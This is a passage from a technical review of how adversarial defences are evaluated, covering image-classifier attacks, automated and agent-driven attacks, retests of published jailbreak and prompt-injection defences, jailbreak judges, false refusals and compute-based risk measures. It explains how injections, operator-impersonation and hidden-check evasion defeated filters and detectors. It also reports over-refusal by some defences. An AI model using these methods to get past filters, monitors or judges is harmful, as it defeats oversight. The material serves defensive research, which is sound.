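Asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses a separate detector for each label, is perhaps the most instructive example. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand their attack because its inventors seemed to have done everything right. But the inventors had tested it by trying to fool all the detectors for wrong labels when fooling one would have been enough, which wasted part of the permitted change to the input.

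The testers sorted their techniques into six themes, and the most common one applied to only seven of the thirteen defences. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and that no automated tool could ever evaluate defences comprehensively. They argue informally that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed set of attacks, but a weaker reason to rule out automation, since a human expert with a limited set of ideas has the same problem. In practice, an automated tool's usefulness depends on how many real defences it can break.

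### Programs that adapt attacks automatically

According to Nasr and colleagues, the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write and run some code. Yao and colleagues automated part of the writing with a program called Adaptive AutoAttack. It starts with a list of known components: attack algorithms and their settings, loss functions, and ways to remove an operation that hinders the attack or approximate it with BPDA. It first looks for a version of the defended network that is easier to attack. It then tries many attacks on a small sample of pictures, keeps the best quarter, and repeats this on larger samples until one attack remains. The next search uses only the pictures that this attack did not break, and the program usually stops after finding three attacks.

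The program found stronger attacks than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences, succeeding on 3 to 51 more images in every hundred, and did about as well as AutoAttack on the other 14. Three of the defences also allow a comparison with attacks designed by hand.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector proposed by Stutz and colleagues in 2020 | 77.6% | 39.5%, or 26.9% with eight attacks | 31.6% |
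| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Detector that counts attack steps | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. In one of the three cases, the program beat the experts using extra computation, and it came close in the other two. For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues had removed the method that Tramèr and colleagues used, so the program had to find another.

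The amount of computation can decide the result. On a k-winners-take-all model with a smaller limit on changes, the default search left 63.6% accuracy, about the same as AutoAttack's 64.9%. When Yao and colleagues increased the time for each attack from at most 3 seconds per picture to 30, accuracy fell to 17.7%, so a tester who stopped at the default would have reported a strong defence.

The program changed the measured accuracy of five adversarially trained models from the top of the RobustBench ranking by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is some further evidence that the models are robust, but Yao and colleagues point out that all the attacks the program found for them were variations on one method already in AutoAttack.

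A program of this kind can only recombine the components on its list, while an agent can write new code. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Agents had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, try a single-step attack, and then build a many-step attack. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy without an attack.

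The best agent on the research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running and made 22 differentiable. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its final attack broke 11. When obfuscated gradients sent its many-step attack in the wrong direction, it never found the right fix. In one case it replaced the gradient of an awkward operation with the sum of the pixels, which is easy to compute but useless for an attack. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. An agent's failure may therefore be due to the age of the code rather than the strength of the defence.

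*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), in the version ICML published later that year, reports that a combination of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. Success on the simplified defences poorly predicted success on the research ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences and Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but Sonnet broke only 13% of the research ones, compared with 30% for Opus.

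Those agents are now well over a year old, and current ones could probably exceed 37%. Panfilov and colleagues describe their newer agents' work on language models as an automated form of adaptive attack. For image defences, it makes sense to run AutoAttack, a search like Yao and colleagues' and a current agent before asking an expert to work on the problem. If all of them fail, the expert still has to read the code, work out which part of the defence is stopping the attacks, and design an attack that gets around it.

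## What happened when published language-model defences were retested

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. In the retest, adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against nine defences and at least 71% of the time against the other three. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted known attack methods to each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with image classifiers. USENIX Security, a large computer-security conference, accepted the study by Nasr and colleagues for 2026.

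### Twelve defences in four groups

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a string optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign change the model by training. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that inspect the model's input or output. Data Sentinel and MELON each run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

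For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best. On agents they mostly used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate injections at a time and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The program fed the scores back and ran for up to 800 queries per scenario. Elsewhere they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, giving it five tries per session, 32 sessions per case, and the methods section of the paper describing the defence. They tried gradient search only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

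| Defence | Group | What the attacker had to achieve | Automated attack | Static or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | prompting | planted agent task | search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompting | planted agent task | search | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | prompting | harmful answer | reinforcement learning | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | training | harmful answer | reinforcement learning | 8% | 100% |
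| StruQ | training | a set phrase | reinforcement learning | 62% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | training | planted agent task | search | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | filter | planted agent task | search | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filter | planted agent task | search | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | filter | planted agent task | search | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | filter | planted agent task | search | 28% | 90% |
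| Data Sentinel | secret knowledge | a switch to another task | reinforcement learning | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | secret knowledge | planted agent task | search | 0% | 89% |

The agent tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. For these tests, the static column gives the success rate of AgentDojo's handwritten attack. For the other four defences, it gives the weak-attack rates from the paper's summary chart, as transcribed by Willison (2025) in *Prompt injection*. According to that transcription, the chart shows 0% for Model Armor, but the paper's detailed results give 28%.

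Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they tested each defence the way its original paper did. Data Sentinel's 80%, for example, is the accuracy with which the hijacked model performed the attacker's task. An undefended model is about as accurate, and the attack got past the detector every time, so the lower number does not indicate a stronger defence.

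PIGuard's 71% attack success rate is more meaningful, since the other filters were tested on the same scenarios with the same model. The search always succeeded against the undefended Gemini agent, so PIGuard stopped 29% of attacks. It did about as well on three other models. But with PIGuard in place, the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to a success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
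|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard probably recognises some injections. It blocks nearly everything, but that can't be the only reason it resists attacks, because Protect AI's detector disrupted just as many ordinary tasks on Gemini and still let 90% of the attacks through. Nobody has tested whether PIGuard would still recognise injections at a setting that left the agent usable.

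The prompting defences barely reduce performance on ordinary tasks, but Nasr and colleagues conclude that they add no robustness. This is true of Gemini but doesn't fit the GPT-5 Mini results, where the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The choice of 80 scenarios doesn't easily explain such a large difference, but luck still could, since the researchers ran the search once per scenario and say its results vary a lot between runs. They expect a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

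### Why each group failed

Prompting defences add text to the same prompt that contains the attack. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching make the user's request more prominent, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. The successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so focusing the agent on the user's request gave it more reason to take that step. RPO's inventors, by contrast, had optimised its added string against a particular collection of jailbreaks, and it gave little protection against others. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them.

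The defences based on training had also used a fixed set of examples. Many of the attacks that beat them imitated messages from the system's operator, which the models had not learned to disregard when they appeared in the wrong place. Training image classifiers on attacks prepared in advance had failed too. Only training that generated new attacks against the current model at every step, as Madry and colleagues did with PGD, produced lasting robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

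Detecting an injection is harder for a filter than for the agent, because the filter's input doesn't include the user's request. Many successful injections read like routine office notes about a policy or a missing record, so a filter that flagged them would also flag many genuine notes. Three of the four filters are also small classifiers, and an attacker who receives their confidence scores can search for wording that lowers them.

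Secret-knowledge defences failed because attackers could satisfy the hidden check and still take control. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and it treats the text as safe if the model returns the key. The successful attack let the model return the key but redefined what the task meant. Early attempts scored badly, but the attacking model then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them. A tester who stopped before that point would have reported that the defence was robust.

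MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and reports an attack if the agent calls the same tools in both runs. An injection that takes effect only in the real run therefore goes undetected. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with access to the paper and code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have protected this agent in at most about one case in five.

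### What static tests missed

AgentDojo's handwritten attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so all seven defences would have looked perfect if tested only with that attack. The adaptive search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time against the same systems.

Nasr and colleagues say the problem is common because public collections of attacks are small and defenders often train on them or on something similar, so a defence can fit the collection without stopping much else. A system overfitted to familiar cases may still be of some use in ordinary machine learning, but an attacker deliberately looks for unfamiliar ones. They add that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

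Their own attacks could become the next static benchmark, so they ask defenders not to treat those attacks as a target. They suggest that researchers without a large budget release their defence in a form that others can easily attack and spend some time trying to break it by hand, since its inventors are often best placed to know where it is weak.

### People against automated search

More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes for attacking AgentDojo agents. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers hid the names of the models and did not say that a defence might be present. Each challenge had at least one successful attacker.

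Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person broke every scenario, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours people, because they made many independent attempts and the search had one run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

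This is still a good reason to include people in a test, because a defender has to worry about any attacker who succeeds, and the crowd succeeded in about nine scenarios where the search failed. It is much weaker evidence that a typical skilled person is better than a search program. The search would probably have done better with several fresh starts.

The competition also shows why the success rate per submission is a bad measure of a defence against human attackers. The organisers ran 30 pairs of challenges, each pair using the same model and task with and without a defence. The defended version had the higher success rate in 17 pairs. For example, 32.5% of submissions against one Gemini model succeeded with Protect AI's detector in place, compared with 12.8% without it. The detector can hardly have helped the attackers. Beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same text lower the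 rate, and some challenges may have had more of them than others. MELON was the exception, with lower rates on five of its six models.

### Which defences and attackers the retest covered

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences to represent a range of techniques, so the results do not estimate the share of all published defences that would fail. They also deliberately left out plan-then-execute systems such as CaMeL, a promising group in which the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted material. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection cannot then add a new action, so the attack would have been guaranteed to fail. The omission is understandable because such designs suit only some tasks, but it means the study does not show that every defence against prompt injection breaks.

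The attackers also had more feedback than many real ones would. The search used each filter's verdict and confidence score, and the reinforcement-learning attacks on jailbreak defences used the model's probabilities for chosen words. A company can withhold this information, limit the number of queries, and ban accounts that keep trying. The study doesn't show how often the attacks would succeed under those restrictions. But on Gemini, half of the successful searches needed 46 queries or fewer even against PIGuard, so a query limit would have to be low.

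Most of the tests covered one defence on one model. The closest to a combination was Meta-SecAlign with a filter or a prompting defence added. Adding PIGuard helped somewhat, reducing the search's success rate from 96% to 64%. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails at once, but they give no success rates for larger stacks like those companies deploy.

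### Eight prompt-injection defences and gradient attacks

Seven months earlier, a different team had reached a similar result with different methods in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025). They tested eight defences on two small agents built on the open models Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Half of their 100 test cases involved direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half involved data theft. Two of the defences did not suit the Llama agent, which left 14 combinations of defence and agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each combination.

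These attacks had white-box access and mostly used versions of GCG adapted to each defence. Against a detector, the search optimised strings both to control the agent and to make the detector less likely to flag them. Against a defence that paraphrases incoming text, it optimised strings to still work after paraphrasing. Strings made for a particular defence usually worked better against it than strings made for another, which is direct evidence that the adaptation mattered and not just the extra computing time.

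The clearest case is a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. How much it caught depended on the attack. It caught 65% of the cases with ordinary GCG strings, which are gibberish, but none of the plain injections, which were ordinary sentences. Zhan and colleagues then switched to an attack that builds readable strings. On the Vicuna agent, the attack's success rate was 76%, up from 24% with ordinary GCG strings, and the filter caught about 1% of the cases.

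Unoptimised injections succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent with no defence, while optimised attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against the agent with a defence. The higher rates more likely reflect the optimisation than any harm done by the defences. A fair estimate of each defence's effect would also require running the optimised attack on the undefended agent.

A defence can also score well by breaking the agent. On Vicuna, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text seemed to work better than the other prompt changes, partly because the agent more often produced garbled output, which counted as a failed attack. Zhan and colleagues did not measure performance on ordinary tasks, so they say their results cannot rank the defences.

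Their attacks were also limited because the optimised string controlled only the agent's first action. It did little to help with the second step of a data theft, where the agent has to send the stolen data on. A better attack would probably have raised the totals.

Both studies tested Protect AI's detector, repetition of the user's request, and some form of delimiter. One team broke these defences with gradient-based attacks on small open models, the other with readable text on much larger ones. This agreement strengthens the conclusion, because it is hard to attribute either result to a quirk of the attack or the model.

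### Circuit Breakers from 2024 to 2025

In 2024, Zou and colleagues published Circuit Breakers, a defence designed to interrupt harmful answers without knowing the attack in advance. The automated attacks then in use had success rates of nearly 0% against it and a few similar defences.

The first challenge used an attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. An attacker who changes these directly is not limited to real words, but needs the model's weights and so cannot attack through an ordinary chat window. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the embedding attack in the original evaluation and succeeded 100% of the time on both released models. The attack was within Zou and colleagues' threat model, since they had included embedding attacks in their own tests. Someone who runs a closed chatbot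 could still consider it outside theirs, because users of the service cannot launch it.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by the company Scale AI, answered that objection. The company hired experienced red-teamers and gave them only a chat window. They attacked Llama-3-8B with each of three open defences, including Circuit Breakers, and CYGNET, a closed model from the same paper as Circuit Breakers. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people could try in turn, each for at most 30 minutes. Other people and then GPT-4o checked the successes.

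On the three open defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, even though two of the six had white-box access. On CYGNET, people succeeded 70.4% of the time, but the original paper had reported 0% for every attack. Li and colleagues caution against comparing those two figures directly, because they did not run the automated attacks on CYGNET themselves. CYGNET had looked more robust than Circuit Breakers under automated attacks, but people found CYGNET easier to break.

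The study can't separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several messages. The automated attacks had one message each, whereas about 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests used several. The automated attacks also ran on default settings and weren't adapted to the defences, so stronger ones might have closed part of the gap.

Nasr and colleagues later tested Circuit Breakers with a reinforcement-learning attack that worked on the text alone, and it reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests. Because the attack optimised partly for the score of HarmBench's automatic judge, they checked the successful attacks by hand. By then Circuit Breakers had failed against changes to the model's embeddings, people in conversation, and a program that wrote ordinary sentences. Its inventors' broad claim had not held up, but the narrower finding that it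 stopped the automated attacks of 2024 still stood.

If Circuit Breakers made attackers work several times harder, that seems to count as a result in principle, even if the defence eventually breaks. Showing this requires measuring the undefended model under the same attack, and neither study does so for Circuit Breakers. The red-teamers' successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average, but that figure excludes failures, and nobody timed the red-teamers on plain Llama-3-8B.

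The search needed a median of 14 queries to succeed against the ordinary Llama model and 37 against Meta-SecAlign, the version trained to resist injections. That is more than two and a half times as many, but a program can still make 37 queries very quickly. Whether such an increase counts as security depends on the final number of queries and on how many the attacker can make.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

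The JBShield defence reads a model's internal states and computes two scores, one for how harmful a request looks and one for how much it looks like a jailbreak. It flags the request only if both scores pass their thresholds. *JBShield* (2025) tests the defence against adaptive attacks by modifying three attacks to manipulate these scores. Their success rates averaged 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4% across five models.

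Derya and Sunar could find neither the exact objective of those attacks nor any code, so they designed their own for Llama-3-8B, with full knowledge of the defence. Their first attack, which only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, succeeded 6.1% of the time because JBShield detected nearly all the prompts. Trying to lower both of JBShield's scores at once raised the success rate only to 14.2%, since changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other. But JBShield raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so an attacker needs to lower just one. An attack on the harmfulness score alone succeeded 50.0% of the time, and one that also tried to weaken refusal succeeded 53.4% of the time.

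Those percentages exclude prompts for which the search produced no candidate. The 50.0% is 47 successes from 94 candidates, and the 53.4% is 47 successes from 88. Both attacks therefore succeeded on 47 of Derya and Sunar's original 100 harmful requests, so the final refinement produced no additional successes. Almost all of the gain came from reading the alarm rule and seeing that attacking one score was enough. JBShield's second component, which adjusts the model's internal states when it detects either signal, reduced the rate to 30.7%, or 27 of the 100 requests.

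They also recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt and repeated the attack each time. The attack succeeded on 43.6% to 64.1% of candidates, so more careful calibration would not have made the defence robust.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), avoids the two-part alarm. It uses the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. RTV measures how closely the current state lines up with this direction at three layers of the network and at each of the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint $v$ of the prompt. Harmless prompts cluster around one typical fingerprint and plain harmful requests around another. RTV computes the distance $D$ to each cluster from

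$$D^2 = (v-m)^{\top} C^{-1} (v-m),$$

where $m$ is the cluster's average and the matrix $C$ describes how its members vary. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which ordinary prompts already differ a lot. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, RTV flags the prompt as unlike either kind. Plain harmful requests pass, and the model is left to refuse them as usual.

With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that the researchers had made to attack JBShield. Stopping there would have repeated the mistake of testing a new defence only with attacks built for an old one. Derya and Sunar also designed two attacks on RTV with full knowledge of its layers, clusters and threshold. The better one succeeded on 7% of prompts. The attacker has to push the model's internal state in one direction to weaken refusal and in the opposite direction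 to resemble a harmless prompt, so most searches ran for a long time without achieving both.

They report that attacking RTV took 13 times as many search steps as attacking JBShield, an average of 514.5 compared with 39.6. The two averages don't seem to treat failed searches the same way. In the JBShield attack, 12 of the 100 searches produced no candidate. If those ran to the limit of 600 steps, they alone would bring the average over all prompts to 72, so the 39.6 probably leaves them out. With failures included for both defences, the average search became roughly five times as long. Dividing the total steps by the number of successes instead gives an increase of about 32 times, because so few attacks on RTV succeeded. The repair made this attack much harder, but the factor of 13 is not a reliable measure of how much.

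An attacker could instead use PAIR, a public model-guided search that produces fluent prompts which also look harmless in the model's internal representations. RTV flagged only 58% of 50 PAIR prompts, against 77% for JBShield, and it also did worse than JBShield on two other standard attacks. The 42% that RTV missed may not all have produced harmful answers, but the figure is far enough above 7% that the strongest known attack on RTV may well be an old one. All these results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters. Both adaptive attacks on RTV were also variants of GCG, and nobody has yet reported adapting a model-guided search to RTV or asking a group of people to attack it.

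## Measuring success, cost and failure to break a system

A PAIR prompt that gets past RTV counts as a successful attack only if the model then gives a harmful answer. Researchers with thousands of answers to check usually use a program, called a judge, to decide which are harmful. The choice of judge can determine which attack looks strongest.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. The third method uses a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows a scoring guide called StrongREJECT. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

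| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
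| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Apart from the last row, the attacks' order under the StrongREJECT guide is almost exactly the reverse of their order under keyword matching. The disagreement over translation is easy to explain. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's final replies, and 31 just translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal phrase but is useless. The other disagreements are harder to settle because there were no human labels. The judges also did not always score the same reply, since some attacks produced several and a separate program chose which one the classifier saw.

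Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT in 2024 because many supposed jailbreaks had produced vague or useless answers. The judge first decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which counts as a success at the 0.5 threshold that Nguyen and colleagues used. An empty reply with two ratings of 1 scores zero, the same as a refusal. JADES, a judge from 2025, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

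*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two collections of replies. JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first collection and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next with 89.5% and 93.0%. The inventors of JADES and of another judge, JailMeter, built the two collections, so the collections might have favoured those judges, but JADES came first on both.

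The judge from JailbreakBench, which asks a model for one overall verdict, did much worse. The second collection has 330 replies, of which people labelled 73 as successes. Mu's percentages imply that this judge reported 85 successes, 30 of them false, and missed 18 real ones. Its attack success rate would have been 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. But more than a third of the successes it reported are wrong.

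The errors will not cancel so neatly for every attack. If the true success rate is $q$, and the judge recognises a share $h$ of real successes but also passes a share $f$ of failures, the measured rate is

$$hq + f(1-q).$$

With $h=90\%$ and $f=5.8\%$, a true success rate of 90% is measured as about 82%, and a true rate of 1% as nearly 7%, so the judge understates the success rates of strong attacks and overstates those of weak ones. Both $h$ and $f$ also vary between systems. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million replies and found that the attack success rates they reported differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. A difference of that size between two defences could come entirely from the judge.

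### Attacks that succeed by fooling the judge

An attack that produces many replies and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to keep replies that the judge overrates. Best-of-N, for example, sends the same request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to its characters, and each try is another chance for a judging error. If the target always refuses and the judge wrongly scores one refusal in 2,000 as a success, the attack would appear to succeed on about 99.3% of requests after 10,000 tries each.

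*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks a judge's verdicts against human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks. Multiplying each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that people confirm, moved Best-of-N to last place. Other attacks use the judge's score to guide their search, so they can learn to exploit its mistakes directly.

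The researchers also tested four more judges on a balanced sample of the labelled replies and found them only slightly better than a coin flip. People had labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already passed, which excluded most plain refusals, and those are easy to judge. This result therefore applies to difficult replies and doesn't necessarily contradict Mu's results. It still matters because these are the replies that papers report as successful attacks.

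Using several judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests they all gave the same wrong verdict. An attacker can also optimise text against the judge itself. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that such attacks can raise a judge's scores substantially, especially when they add long strings, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on its prompt and underlying model.

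A tester can reduce scoring errors by using one judge to guide the search and a different one for the final score. People can also check the attacks scored as successful, as Nasr and colleagues did for all their attacks.

### Validating a judge against human labels

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence and reporting the results of more than one judge. The replies should come from the attack and defence under test, because both can change the text in ways the judge has never seen. They cite an earlier finding that judges wrongly passed more replies from models with Circuit Breakers than from ordinary models.

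Labellers need a written definition of success before they start. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, whereas StrongREJECT gives credit only for specific and convincing answers. It also helps to hide which system wrote each reply and to have two people label it independently. Even careful labellers disagree. Three people labelled each reply in Mu's first collection, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

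The sample should include replies that the judge failed as well as ones it passed. Suppose a judge passes 100 of 1,000 replies, and people check 50 from each group. They confirm 40 of the 50 reported successes and find 2 real successes among the 50 reported failures. The estimated number of real successes is

$$100\times\tfrac{40}{50} + 900\times\tfrac{2}{50} = 80+36 = 116.$$

The success rate is 10% by the judge's labels and 11.6% after correction. Correcting only for precision, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, would give 8%. The estimate of 36 missed successes is very rough, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 123, so in a case like this it would be better to check more of the responses labelled as failures.

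### False refusals

A defence can stop every attack by refusing every request, so Beyer and colleagues ask researchers always to report false refusals alongside attack success rates. Good prompts for testing this sound dangerous but are plainly harmless, such as a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop. A request for a sample phishing email "to learn the warning signs" is less suitable, because a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse it.

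*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for several defences on the same small Llama model. Its own defence, also called TRACE, trains the model to consider where a conversation is heading before it answers. The success rates are averages over seven multi-turn attacks. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what the success rate would be if the undefended model refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, until it answered as few harmless ones as the defended model.

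| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts answered | Success rate with indiscriminate refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% | 74.9% |
| Self-Reminder | 44.0% | 61.1% | 49.2% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% | 42.8% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% | 74.9% |

Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, does little better than indiscriminate refusal. STAIR has a lower attack success rate than Red-Queen-Guard, but refusing more requests of every kind could account for about three-quarters of its improvement over the undefended model. In one case, STAIR refused to help a composer with a melody for an erotic film. Red-Queen-Guard is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which the success rates alone would not show.

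TRACE has the best figures in both columns, but it trained on conversations from five of the seven attacks, and none of the attacks was adapted to it. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the format of its reasoning might be able to manipulate it.

Small false-refusal rates matter because most users are not attackers. If a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 attacks a day, a filter that blocks 1% of the harmless requests and 90% of the attacks would stop 10,000 legitimate requests and 90 attacks. Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would be attacks. Testers should measure false refusals on ordinary traffic as well as on collections of tricky harmless prompts, which exaggerate how often most users would be wrongly refused. The fairest way to compare filters with adjustable thresholds is to set them all to the same false-refusal rate. For agents, the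 equivalent measure is how many ordinary tasks they still complete with the defence in place.

### What a fixed number of queries hides

If an attack breaks one model on the first query and another only on the tenth, its success rate at ten queries is 100% on both. The query limit can also affect which attack scores higher. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, repeated rewriting beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points on one model when rewriting could collect up to 25 replies and DeepInception only one. When each could collect five, rewriting lost by 50 points. The second test also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

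Giving every attack the same number of queries is still not enough, because some attacks use far more computation per query. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures this computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. Each step of a template attack requires one reply from the target and one evaluation by the judge. Model-guided search (PAIR in this paper) also requires running the attacking model.

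Each step of gradient search (GCG) tries 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which they count as three more passes through the model. The cost of a step is therefore

$$c_{\text{GCG}} \approx 131\cdot 2N L_{\text{opt}} + 2N L_{\text{gen}} + c_{\text{judge}},$$

where $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus the added string, and $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the reply. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 100-token input and a 250-token reply, the search takes about 210 trillion operations (210 TFLOPs) and the reply takes 4. A count of queries would treat this as one query, the same as a template.

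To compare attacks, Ehghaghi and colleagues run each one on $m$ requests and record the step $t_i^*$ at which request $i$ first succeeds. If a request never succeeds, $t_i^*$ is the last step allowed. The risk after $\lambda$ steps is the share of requests broken by then, and the compute is the average amount spent on a request:

$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{\text{request } i \text{ broken within } \lambda \text{ steps}\},\qquad
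\bar C(\lambda)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,\,t_i^*)} c_t .$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$. Plotting $\hat R$ against $\bar C$ as $\lambda$ increases gives the risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is the first point at which the curve reaches one half:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}.$$

Suppose an attack uses 10 TFLOPs per step on each of four requests. It succeeds on one request at step 1, another at step 2 and a third at step 5, but never on the fourth. After one step, the risk is 25% and the average compute is 10 TFLOPs per request. After two steps, the risk is 50%. The first request has used 10 TFLOPs and the other three 20 each, so the compute to 50% risk is the average, 17.5. After ten steps, the risk is 75% and the average is 45, mostly because of the request that never broke.

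### Two comparisons from the risk-compute study

The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs for three open models, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. Tulu3 RLVR is an 8-billion-parameter model after its final stage of training. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

| Model | Gradient search | Model-guided search | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
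| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

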